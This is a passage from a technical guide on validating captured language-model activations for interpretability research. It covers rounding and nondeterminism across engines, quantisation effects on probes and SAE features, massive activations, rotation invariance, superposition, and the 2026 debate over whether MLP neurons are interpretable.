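The second test checks that the contributions add up to the residual stream. For Qwen3-8B, the embedding plus 36 attention outputs and 36 MLP outputs should equal the hidden state after the last block, before the final normalisation. A partial sum from one of four GPUs clearly fails this test. But even correct tensors won't match exactly, because the model rounds after each addition. If a coordinate stays near 100, each rounding moves it by up to 0.25, and 72 roundings typically add up to an error of about 1.2.

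Checking each addition separately is stricter than checking the total. In Hugging Face's ordinary code, adding the captured attention output to x in bfloat16 should give exactly x′. This check can also detect two layers stored in the wrong order, which checking the total can't. Gemma 2 normalises each contribution before adding it, so the researcher has to capture its contributions after the normalisation.

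The third test passes a captured hidden state through the remaining layers to see if the original output comes back. It uses the file saved earlier for "The capital of France is" and runs the model on a different prompt of the same length:

```python
saved = torch.load("block20.pt")["hidden"].to("cuda")
other = tokenizer("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")

def swap(module, args):
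    return (saved,) + args[1:]

handle = model.model.layers[20].register_forward_pre_hook(swap)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        recovered = model(**other).logits
finally:
    handle.remove()

with torch.no_grad():
    original = model(**inputs).logits
print((recovered - original).abs().max())
```

If the capture is right, the model should now give the logits for France. On the same GPU with the same software, their difference from the original logits for France should be exactly 0. A wrong layer, an already normalised state, a lost token or a storage error will give a nonzero difference. The test uses the Italian prompt because, with the French one, it would also pass if the hook did nothing.

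The fourth test runs one prompt alone and then in a padded batch. If the other prompt in the batch has 20 tokens, the software adds 15 padding tokens to "The capital of France is", and the hidden states of the five real tokens should hardly change. A large change means that real tokens attend to the padding, or that the code reads the wrong row or position. Left padding is harder to handle because the causal mask already stops real tokens from attending to padding on their right. Left padding also shifts the position of every real token. This is harmless in Qwen3-8B, where only the distances between tokens matter, but GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, so the software has to count positions from the first real token. Sending both prompts together to an inference engine tests the code that splits its flat batches back into separate prompts.

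The last test, for studies that use attention patterns, checks that each row sums to one and that the entries for later tokens are zero. It catches scores captured before the softmax and sums taken over the wrong dimension, but it can't show that the scores are right. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each weight by at most 0.4%, so a row summed in 32-bit precision should be within 0.4% of one. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, however, rows sum to less than one because heads can leave part of their weight unassigned.

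### What nnterp and TransformerLens check

nnterp runs four checks whenever it loads a model. According to Dumas, it checks that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. Researchers can run the same suite on their own models with `python -m nnterp run_tests`.

Dumas describes these as sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle bugs. For example, the shape check can't distinguish the seven tensors in Qwen3-8B that share a shape. A logit comparison is less necessary with nnterp, because it runs Hugging Face's own code, but the second and third tests above are still worth doing.

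TransformerLens has a more elaborate set of tests, mainly for its developers. The tests load GPT-2 through the new bridge with raw weights, with processed weights, and with raw weights under the old capture-point names. They also load it through the older `HookedTransformer`, with and without processing. A user whose logits don't match Hugging Face's can make similar comparisons. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` adds the old names but leaves the weights unchanged. If the logits match in this mode and the probabilities are wrong only with processing, the fault is in the folding or centring. If the outputs are already wrong without processing, the fault is in the forward pass, according to TransformerLens.

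### Why two correct runs still differ

Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Recall that 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 in bfloat16, where the next number is 258. Suppose a GPU has to add 256 and seven ones, with each core adding its share from left to right:

| How the GPU divides the work | Partial sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One core adds all eight numbers | 256 | 256 |
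| Two cores add four numbers each | 256, 4 | 260 |
| Four cores add two numbers each | 256, 2, 2, 2 | 262 |

The exact answer is 263. GPUs normally keep running sums in 32 bits, so real differences are much smaller than this. They can still make the final result round to an adjacent 16-bit value, and that difference carries into later blocks.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that the common explanation for this, that GPU cores finish in a random order, is mostly wrong. A language model's forward pass uses almost no operations whose results depend on which core finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits each time. The third test can therefore require a difference of exactly 0.

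The batch size affects the order in which a GPU adds numbers. With many rows, the GPU can give each core whole sums to compute. With few rows, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores or switches to a different instruction. In one example, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. The difference is exaggerated because the example adds thousands of products of up to a million that nearly cancel, but smaller differences occur in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. On a shared server, the batch size depends on other users' requests, so the same prompt can give different activations on different runs.

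Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by adding each row's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention needs particular care because an ordinary kernel might split 1,000 keys into four parts of 250 in one run and into a different number of parts in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts instead, so it always uses three of 256 and one of 232.

To test the batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token. The ordinary kernels produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same throughout. These kernels were slower. A job on Qwen3-8B that normally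 took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that SGLang has since built on these kernels.

Splitting a model across more GPUs also changes the order of addition, because all-reduce sums partial results from each GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) compared the probabilities from Qwen3-8B in vLLM on four GPUs with those from the same weights in training software that didn't split the matrices. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the difference only slightly. Kernels that also fix the order of addition across GPUs made the probabilities identical to the last bit.

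### Hugging Face against vLLM

The best measurements of engine mismatch come from reinforcement learning, where developers often generate text with vLLM and then recompute its probabilities with Hugging Face's code for training. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions by averaging the difference in log-probability over the tokens vLLM generated. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the estimate was 0.00038 per token. For small differences, the divergence is about half the mean squared difference in log-probability, so this corresponds to a typical difference of about 3% in a token's probability.

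Part of the mismatch comes from where the software rounds. Fused kernels keep some intermediate results at 32 bits, while separate kernels round them to 16 bits at each step. Ke and colleagues changed Hugging Face's code to keep 32 bits in three such places: the query and key normalisation followed by position rotation, the MLP's gating, and the residual addition followed by normalisation. Together, these changes reduced the divergence for Qwen3-8B-Base by only 12.5%. Changing the gating alone increased the divergence, so raising one engine's precision doesn't necessarily bring its results closer to another's.

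Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared log-probabilities at 6,000 positions, for tokens that both engines ranked in their top 256. They used two older Qwen models, an ordinary (dense) one with 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts one:

| Difference in log-probability | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
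| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| 99% of differences are at most | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Share of differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

Pape and colleagues found smaller differences, mostly below 0.01, but they ran everything in float16 and looked only at the most likely token. Float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that switching from bfloat16 to float16 made the mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller. The switch is easy to try when an engine has to match Hugging Face closely and the model's activations stay within float16's range.

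Small differences can still change the text. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found positions where two engines running the same Qwen3-8B weights gave different most likely next tokens. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version also changes replies, especially in reasoning models. After the first different token, the two runs are processing different texts, so comparing their activations is meaningless. Tests should therefore feed the same saved token IDs to both engines.

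These studies mostly measured probabilities, and the hidden states at a given layer may agree more closely or less closely than the probabilities do. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches in hidden states can cause bugs when a draft model trained on Hugging Face's states runs in vLLM. A probe fitted in one engine and used in the other carries the same risk.

Comparing the hidden states layer by layer also helps to distinguish rounding error from a bug. Pape and colleagues did this and found that small differences accumulated with depth, with no single layer responsible. A sudden jump in the difference at one layer of a dense model therefore suggests a bug.

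### When a token switches expert

Mixture-of-experts models don't follow this pattern of gradual drift, because their routers send each token only to the experts with the highest scores. Suppose a router selects four experts, and the fourth-highest score is 1.503 while the fifth is 1.501. A rounding difference of 0.003 can swap the two, and the token then passes through an MLP with entirely different weights. The change affects later blocks and, through attention, later tokens.

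Switches like this are common. In the mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues tested, the two engines chose different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 of 24 layers per token. They chose the same experts in every layer at only 8.0% of the tested positions. The standard deviation in log-probability was 0.240 at those positions and 0.457 where the choices differed in at least seven layers. Even 0.240 is three times the figure for the dense model. This may be because earlier tokens had switched experts, but Yu and colleagues could not isolate this effect.

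TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a much lower figure for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. At half precision, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 relative to the default model. Yu and colleagues compared two separate engines, which probably explains much of the difference. To reduce the error, TransformerLens recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

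For mixture-of-experts models, a test on the largest difference between two engines' tensors will often fail even when nothing is wrong, because the engines can send the same token to different experts. It's better to record which experts each token used and to look at the median difference. Making one engine use the other's expert choices removes these mismatches, so any large difference that remains needs another explanation.

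### Can a quantised model stand in for the original?

A 4-bit copy of a model needs roughly a quarter of the memory, so it is tempting to capture activations from the copy and treat them as the original's. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) measures the error this introduces by running the same tokens through both models. If h is the original hidden state and ĥ the quantised model's, the relative error at each layer is

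‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

It also measures the cosine between the error a block receives and the error it adds. The errors build up if the cosine is positive and partly cancel if it is negative.

Quantisation errors are systematic enough to detect. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, gave the same prompts to 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of several models, including Qwen3-8B, and trained a linear probe to identify the version from the last token's hidden state. Chance accuracy was one third. The probe was right nearly every time from the first quantised layer through the middle layers, and its accuracy fell but stayed above 80% in the final third of the layers. When they fed the three versions' replies into the 16-bit model and trained a probe on those hidden states, it was right less than 40% of the time. So a quantised model can write almost the same text as the original with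 measurably different activations.

This can mislead anyone who mixes precisions in one dataset. If most of the true statements come from a 16-bit run and most of the false ones from a 4-bit run, a "truth" probe can succeed by detecting the precision. But the result doesn't show that an ordinary truth probe would fail on the quantised model, because a probe with thousands of coordinates can detect a consistent shift that is too small to affect anything else.

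Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested SAE features more directly. Duan applied an SAE trained on the original Gemma-2-2B to quantised versions of the model and counted a feature as surviving if its activations on the same tokens had a correlation above 0.9 with the original ones. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

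| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, but nearly a fifth of its features had changed. Features with high peak activations were the most likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

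The 4-bit result is probably too pessimistic for the quantised models people normally use. Duan rounded each weight to the nearest available value, with one scale for each row of the matrix. This damaged the model badly, raising perplexity by 46%. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ quantise weights more carefully. The survival threshold is also strict, since at 6 bits no feature had a correlation below 0.5.

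Other studies are more reassuring, but they use coarser measures. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found no drastic change at 4 or 8 bits. One of its measures was the number of neurons that stay close to zero on every input, which can stay the same while individual activations change. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that SAEs worked only slightly worse after pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. It mostly used overall scores, such as how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. In Duan's pruning test, only 38.6% of Gemma's features survived the removal of just 16% of the weights in the targeted matrices.

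For most purposes, 8-bit activations seem an acceptable substitute, after a check on a small sample. A 4-bit model should be treated as a separate model. If people will use the 4-bit model, researchers should capture activations from it and refit or revalidate their probes. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had picked up a preference from training data that didn't openly express it. Nothing changed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the preference shifted while the models still wrote fluently, so an audit of the 16-bit version could have reached the wrong conclusion about the 4-bit model.

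### Setting a tolerance

A sensible tolerance for differences depends on the size of the effect under study, measured in the same units.

For a probe with weights w, the relevant quantity is the change in its score between two runs, A and B, on the same token:

d = w · (h_B − h_A)

Suppose true statements score 2 on average and false ones −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probe is right 97.7% of the time. If d varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a standard deviation of 1, it falls to 92%. A constant shift of 1 also lowers accuracy to about 92%, but refitting the threshold in the new engine restores the original accuracy.

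A tolerance of one tenth of the effect's natural spread is therefore a reasonable starting point, because independent noise of that size widens the spread by only 0.5%. That tolerance may be too loose when errors feed back into the system. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, the small mismatch between vLLM and Hugging Face made reinforcement learning collapse in all four models they trained.

An intervention's effect should be compared with the normal variation between unedited runs. Suppose two unedited runs with different batch sizes typically differ by 0.08 in the logit of "Paris". If an edit raises that logit by 0.5, the effect is clear from a single prompt. If the edit raises it by only 0.05, averaging over 100 prompts reduces random noise from 0.08 to 0.008, which is low enough to detect the effect. Averaging doesn't remove a constant difference between engines, so the edited and unedited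 runs should use the same engine and, if possible, the same batches.

The tolerance must also be tight enough to catch real mistakes. An easy check is to deliberately compare a capture with the neighbouring layer and confirm that the test fails. A cosine similarity test often passes when it shouldn't, because a few huge coordinates can dominate the result. For example, two vectors that share one coordinate of 1,000 have a cosine similarity of 0.996 even if their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated and around 1 in size. Comparing each coordinate's error with that coordinate's usual spread over many tokens would reveal the mismatch.

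## What single coordinates and neurons mean

Even when a capture passes these tests, a hidden state from Qwen3-8B is still just 4,096 unlabelled values. In the residual stream, there is usually no good answer to what a single value stands for, even the largest, and a short proof shows why. MLP neurons are a different case, and researchers argued about them through the autumn of 2026.

### What raw values look like

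The norm (length) of the hidden state grows with depth. *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) estimated that in GPT-2 XL it grows by about 4.5% per layer, or about eightfold over 48 blocks. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a longer vector doesn't carry more information, and a late layer has to write a larger vector than an early one to change the next layer's input by the same proportion. A steering vector of fixed length therefore has a stronger effect in an early block than in a late one.

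Most values within a vector are small, but a few can be in the hundreds or thousands. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activations" for values above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median size in their hidden state. In the models studied, these values sat in a few fixed coordinates, at the first token and sometimes also at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly after one early block and stayed almost constant through the middle of the model, whatever the prompt.

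Sun and colleagues then changed only these few numbers in one layer of Llama 2 7B. Setting them to zero ruined the model's predictions and lowered its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks from about 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages over many texts made almost no difference. So the model depends on these values, but they carry hardly any information about the prompt and work like constants.

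### Why models have them

The model probably uses such a constant in attention. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are around 1. The root mean square is 15.7, so before the gain, RMSNorm turns the large coordinate into 64 and the rest into about 0.06. The normalised vector is then nearly the same for every prompt, and so are the keys and values that each head computes from it. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, but the head can still add almost nothing to the stream by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which researchers call an attention sink.

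Sun and colleagues supported this account by training GPT-2 models with an extra learned key and value in each head to serve as a sink. These models did not develop massive activations. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues instead gave each head a learned gate that can scale down its output. With the gate, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activations shrank too. Alibaba adopted the gate in Qwen3-Next.

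The sink and the massive activation are distinct, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the two occur together largely because modern transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer, and that changing this normalisation stops them from occurring together.

The optimiser can also affect whether massive activations appear. For *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, a single normalisation gain per layer and an extra learned matrix after the embedding. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a normal distribution, was 0.04, against about 1,800 for a conventionally trained model. Massive activations therefore aren't inevitable, and it is worth checking for them in each model. Qwen3-8B uses ordinary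 attention without the gate, so it should have them. Its tokeniser adds no start token, so they should appear at whatever word comes first.

### What one large coordinate does to an analysis

Take four hidden states with three coordinates each. The first coordinate is large and has nothing to do with language. The other two are 1 for French text and −1 for English:

| Text | Raw vector | Standardised vector |
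|---|---|---|
| French A | (104, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| French B | (96, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| English A | (104, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| English B | (96, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |

The raw vectors for French A and English B have a cosine similarity of 0.9996, although they represent different languages. The first principal component doesn't separate the languages either. The three coordinates have variances of 16, 1 and 1, so this component is the first coordinate, which accounts for 89% of the variance, and French and English are evenly mixed along it.

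Standardising a coordinate means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which are 100 and 4 for the first coordinate. After standardising, French A and English B have a cosine similarity of −1. Every coordinate has variance 1, but the two language coordinates move together, so their shared direction has variance 2 out of a total of 3. This direction becomes the first principal component and separates French from English.

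Standardising can also distort the data. A coordinate that hardly varies may contain little except noise, which standardising scales up to the same size as the variation in the other coordinates. Standardising can also shrink ordinary variation if a coordinate has massive activations at only a few tokens. If a coordinate is 1,000 at one token in a thousand and varies by about 1 elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 32, and dividing by that reduces the ordinary variation to 0.03. The means and standard deviations should therefore be computed without the first tokens.

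### Rotating the residual stream

Standardising treats the coordinates as the natural parts of a hidden state, but the architecture gives no reason to. Let R be any rotation of the 4,096-dimensional space, which means RᵀR = I. Fold the normalisation gains into the matrices that follow them, as described earlier, and let N(x) be x divided by its root mean square. Now change the weights as follows:

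- Each embedding vector e becomes Re.
- Each matrix W that writes to the stream (the attention output matrix and `down_proj`) becomes RW.
- Each matrix W that reads from it (queries, keys, values, `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and the unembedding) becomes WRᵀ.

Suppose a layer now receives Rx where it used to receive x. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so N(Rx) = R · N(x). The layer's reading matrix gives

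WRᵀ · R · N(x) = W · N(x)

This is exactly what it gave before, so every query, key, value and neuron is unchanged. If the layer used to write Wz, it now writes RWz, and the stream becomes

Rx + RWz = R(x + Wz)

The stream is rotated at the start and stays rotated after every layer. The unembedding undoes the rotation in the same way, so the logits are identical apart from rounding.

The proof requires normalisation to scale the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length. RMSNorm does this once its gain is folded into the next weights. Until then, the gain scales each coordinate separately, so the order of scaling and rotating matters. LayerNorm doesn't meet the condition because it also subtracts the mean, which a rotation changes. In GPT-2, centring the weights as described earlier lets RMSNorm replace LayerNorm, and the proof then applies.

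Engineers use this freedom when quantising models. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the model first, because a rotation can spread a single coordinate with value 1,000 evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, at a magnitude of about 16 each, so that no outlier distorts the scale factors.

Infinitely many rotated versions of Qwen3-8B behave identically but have different numbers in coordinate 1,415 of every hidden state, so a claim about that coordinate alone can't be a claim about how the model behaves. Rotation preserves distances, dot products, cosine similarities and the variance along each principal component, but not the rankings of the largest coordinates or the result of standardising. An ordinary linear probe works equally well after a rotation, because its weight vector can rotate with the data.

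In practice, trained models do treat some coordinates differently, since massive activations consistently appear in the same few. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) attributes this, mostly by elimination, to the optimiser Adam. Adam scales each weight's update by the history of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. The outlier-free model of Park and colleagues fits this explanation, as it was trained mostly with an optimiser that updates whole matrices. But a coordinate that stands out after training may hold only a constant, as the experiments on Llama 2 showed.

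### Why neurons are different

The same trick doesn't work inside the MLP, because the gating function acts on each coordinate separately. For two gate inputs (1, −1), the function z · sigmoid(z) gives (0.73, −0.27). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees, applying the function and rotating back gives (0.80, −0.80). Changing the surrounding matrices generally can't correct this difference, so rotating the neurons gives a different model.

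The nonlinearity gives the MLP a preferred basis. The only changes that leave the model's output the same are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's row of `up_proj` by a constant while dividing its column of `down_proj` by the same constant. Each neuron is therefore a real unit of the computation, but its sign is a convention, because a constant of −1 flips the sign without affecting the model.

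This makes it reasonable to study neurons one at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that each one has a single meaning. Some neurons in language models respond only to French text, while others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to half a dozen unrelated phrases. For several years, most researchers explained polysemantic neurons by superposition.

### Superposition

The idea is that a model can store more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once. Take three features, a, b and c, and only two coordinates. Give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

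a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The model stores a set of active features by adding their directions. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features | Stored vector | Reading for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| b | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
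| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it perfectly. Two active features interfere with each other, and three cancel out. But if each feature is active independently 1% of the time, two or more are active in only about 1% of the cases where any are. The model can therefore represent a third feature with a small error rate. Larger spaces have far more room for extra features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so a model can fit many more than 4,096 directions that barely interfere.

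In this example, both coordinates respond to more than one feature, so if they were neurons they would be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, there are as many neurons as features, and the features are at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons. For example, two features along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer would each activate both neurons. The other two ways involve features that the model represents non-linearly and compositional codes that have no separate features.

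### What a sparse autoencoder does

If superposition is right, the useful units are directions, and someone has to find them. A sparse autoencoder learns them from captured activations. For an activation x it computes feature strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most feature strengths end up at zero. Each column of D is a feature's direction, with its length fixed at one. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. In the three-feature example, an SAE could rebuild nearly every point with one active feature, while b and c each need two of the original coordinates.

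A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a short list of active features for each token, and researchers (or another model) label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. *The Story So Far*, a history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an early success, a feature for "God" in a toy model with 512 neurons. Current SAEs are much larger. One by Adam Karvonen, hosted on Neuronpedia (2026), has about 65,000 features for the residual stream of Qwen3-32B, nearly 13 for each of the stream's 5,120 coordinates.

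### The evidence against SAEs

An SAE's objective rewards short descriptions of activations, but the features it learns may not be the units the model uses. Several known faults come from this mismatch. Barez and colleagues list failure modes including dead features, duplicates, splitting, absorption and instability across random seeds. Absorption can occur, for example, when the model has one direction for "starts with s" and another for the word "short". Both are present whenever "short" appears, so the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with s" direction to the one for "short". The "starts with s" feature then stays off for "short", which would mislead anyone relying on its label.

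A more serious problem is that the features an SAE learns depend on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on one MLP of Llama 3 8B with different starting values, and only about 30% of the features matched. If the model had one true list of features and SAEs recovered it, the runs should have agreed far more often.

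Researchers have also trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The usual aggregate scores, for reconstruction and for how well automatic labels fit, were often similar to those for trained models. A random network still maps the same word to similar vectors each time, so its activations keep much of the structure of the text, and an SAE can find a readable feature for a particular word. Some features from trained models do clearly reflect learned computation, but good aggregate scores don't prove this. An SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model is therefore a sensible control for any claim that relies on those scores.

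SAEs have done poorly at some practical tasks too. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests when the data differed from the training set. Anthropic, which did much of the early SAE work, has also partly changed its focus. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at decomposing models into interpretable components, and now gives more weight to monitoring and finding the causes of misbehaviour. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgent safety work, so the change isn't an admission that decomposition failed.

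Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Researchers originally trained SAEs because they thought neurons gave no compact account of what a model was doing. If neurons do give one, they have a large advantage over SAEs, because they reconstruct the MLP's output exactly, while an SAE only approximates it.

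### Cammarata's case for neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published a much bolder version of this view. He co-wrote the 2020 work that made polysemantic neurons famous and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its own evidence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Part of Cammarata's case comes from InceptionV1, an old image classifier. One of its neurons responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and had long been the standard example of a neuron that mixes features arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation.

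Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than one reinterpreted neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were readable. After changing the architecture but keeping the same size and training data, he puts the share of readable neurons at 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things. He found that the neurons covered broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

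For language models, he describes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect patterns related to those it already detects during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He also classifies neuron poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so most neurons have two. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

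Cammarata qualifies the 90% figure in a long footnote. The share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks, how deep the layer is, and what counts as one thing. For example, his "Titanic" neuron responds strongly to the ship, but weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. He included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

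### Why 90% and 1.7% don't compare

Many readers compare the 90% figure with one from Cammarata's own 2023 OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Almost everything differed between the two measurements.

The old project studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. The neuron passed if the predictions matched well enough, so a neuron with one clear function would fail if GPT-4 described it badly. The new audit tests whether a pole has one main function by judging the texts that activate it, which doesn't require predicting activation values.

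Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the share that have a single meaning. If 100 neurons each respond to one topic when positive and to an unrelated topic when negative, none of the neurons has a single meaning, but all 200 poles do. Counting poles is fair for Qwen3's gated neurons, which can be strongly active in both directions. GPT-2's neurons effectively have only one pole, because their activation function hardly goes below zero.

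Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Because this comparison uses the same model, newer models can't fully explain the rise from 1.7%. But it doesn't separate the effect of better tools from that of a more lenient question, and I know of no published figure that does.

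Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, since several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron shows why a loose definition matters. Its history makes the connection understandable, but someone who built a monitor on the label "iy" would not expect it. Nanda also worries that knowing what a neuron does on its own doesn't guarantee knowing what it does in combination with others.

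### Testing neurons by prediction

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgement. It tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They didn't zero any neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token, so the true share of MLP neurons in use is somewhat higher.

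They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. Counting modes is a better test of polysemanticity than checking whether the activating texts look alike, because texts that look unrelated may trigger the same computation. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

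AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which a judge model used to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

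Vague labels would be unlikely to produce these results, which move the debate well beyond the essay. But a judge that is right 95% of the time can still make a poor alarm if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so about five out of six flags are false. Random text is also the easiest contrast. Distinguishing the *Titanic* from other shipwrecks would be a harder test of whether a description is precise.

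*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), is an outside check of sorts on the sparsity result. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model, against 37.9% in the smallest) but a larger number, because they have so many more. From layer counts and MLP widths, I calculate that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs roughly 14,000 neurons per token and the largest roughly 287,000, which agrees with the roughly twentyfold increase reported in the post. A person could perhaps read 320 descriptions for one layer, but not 287,000 for each token, so explaining one prediction in full would take a good deal of automation or summarising even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

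### Useful, but weaker than a trained classifier

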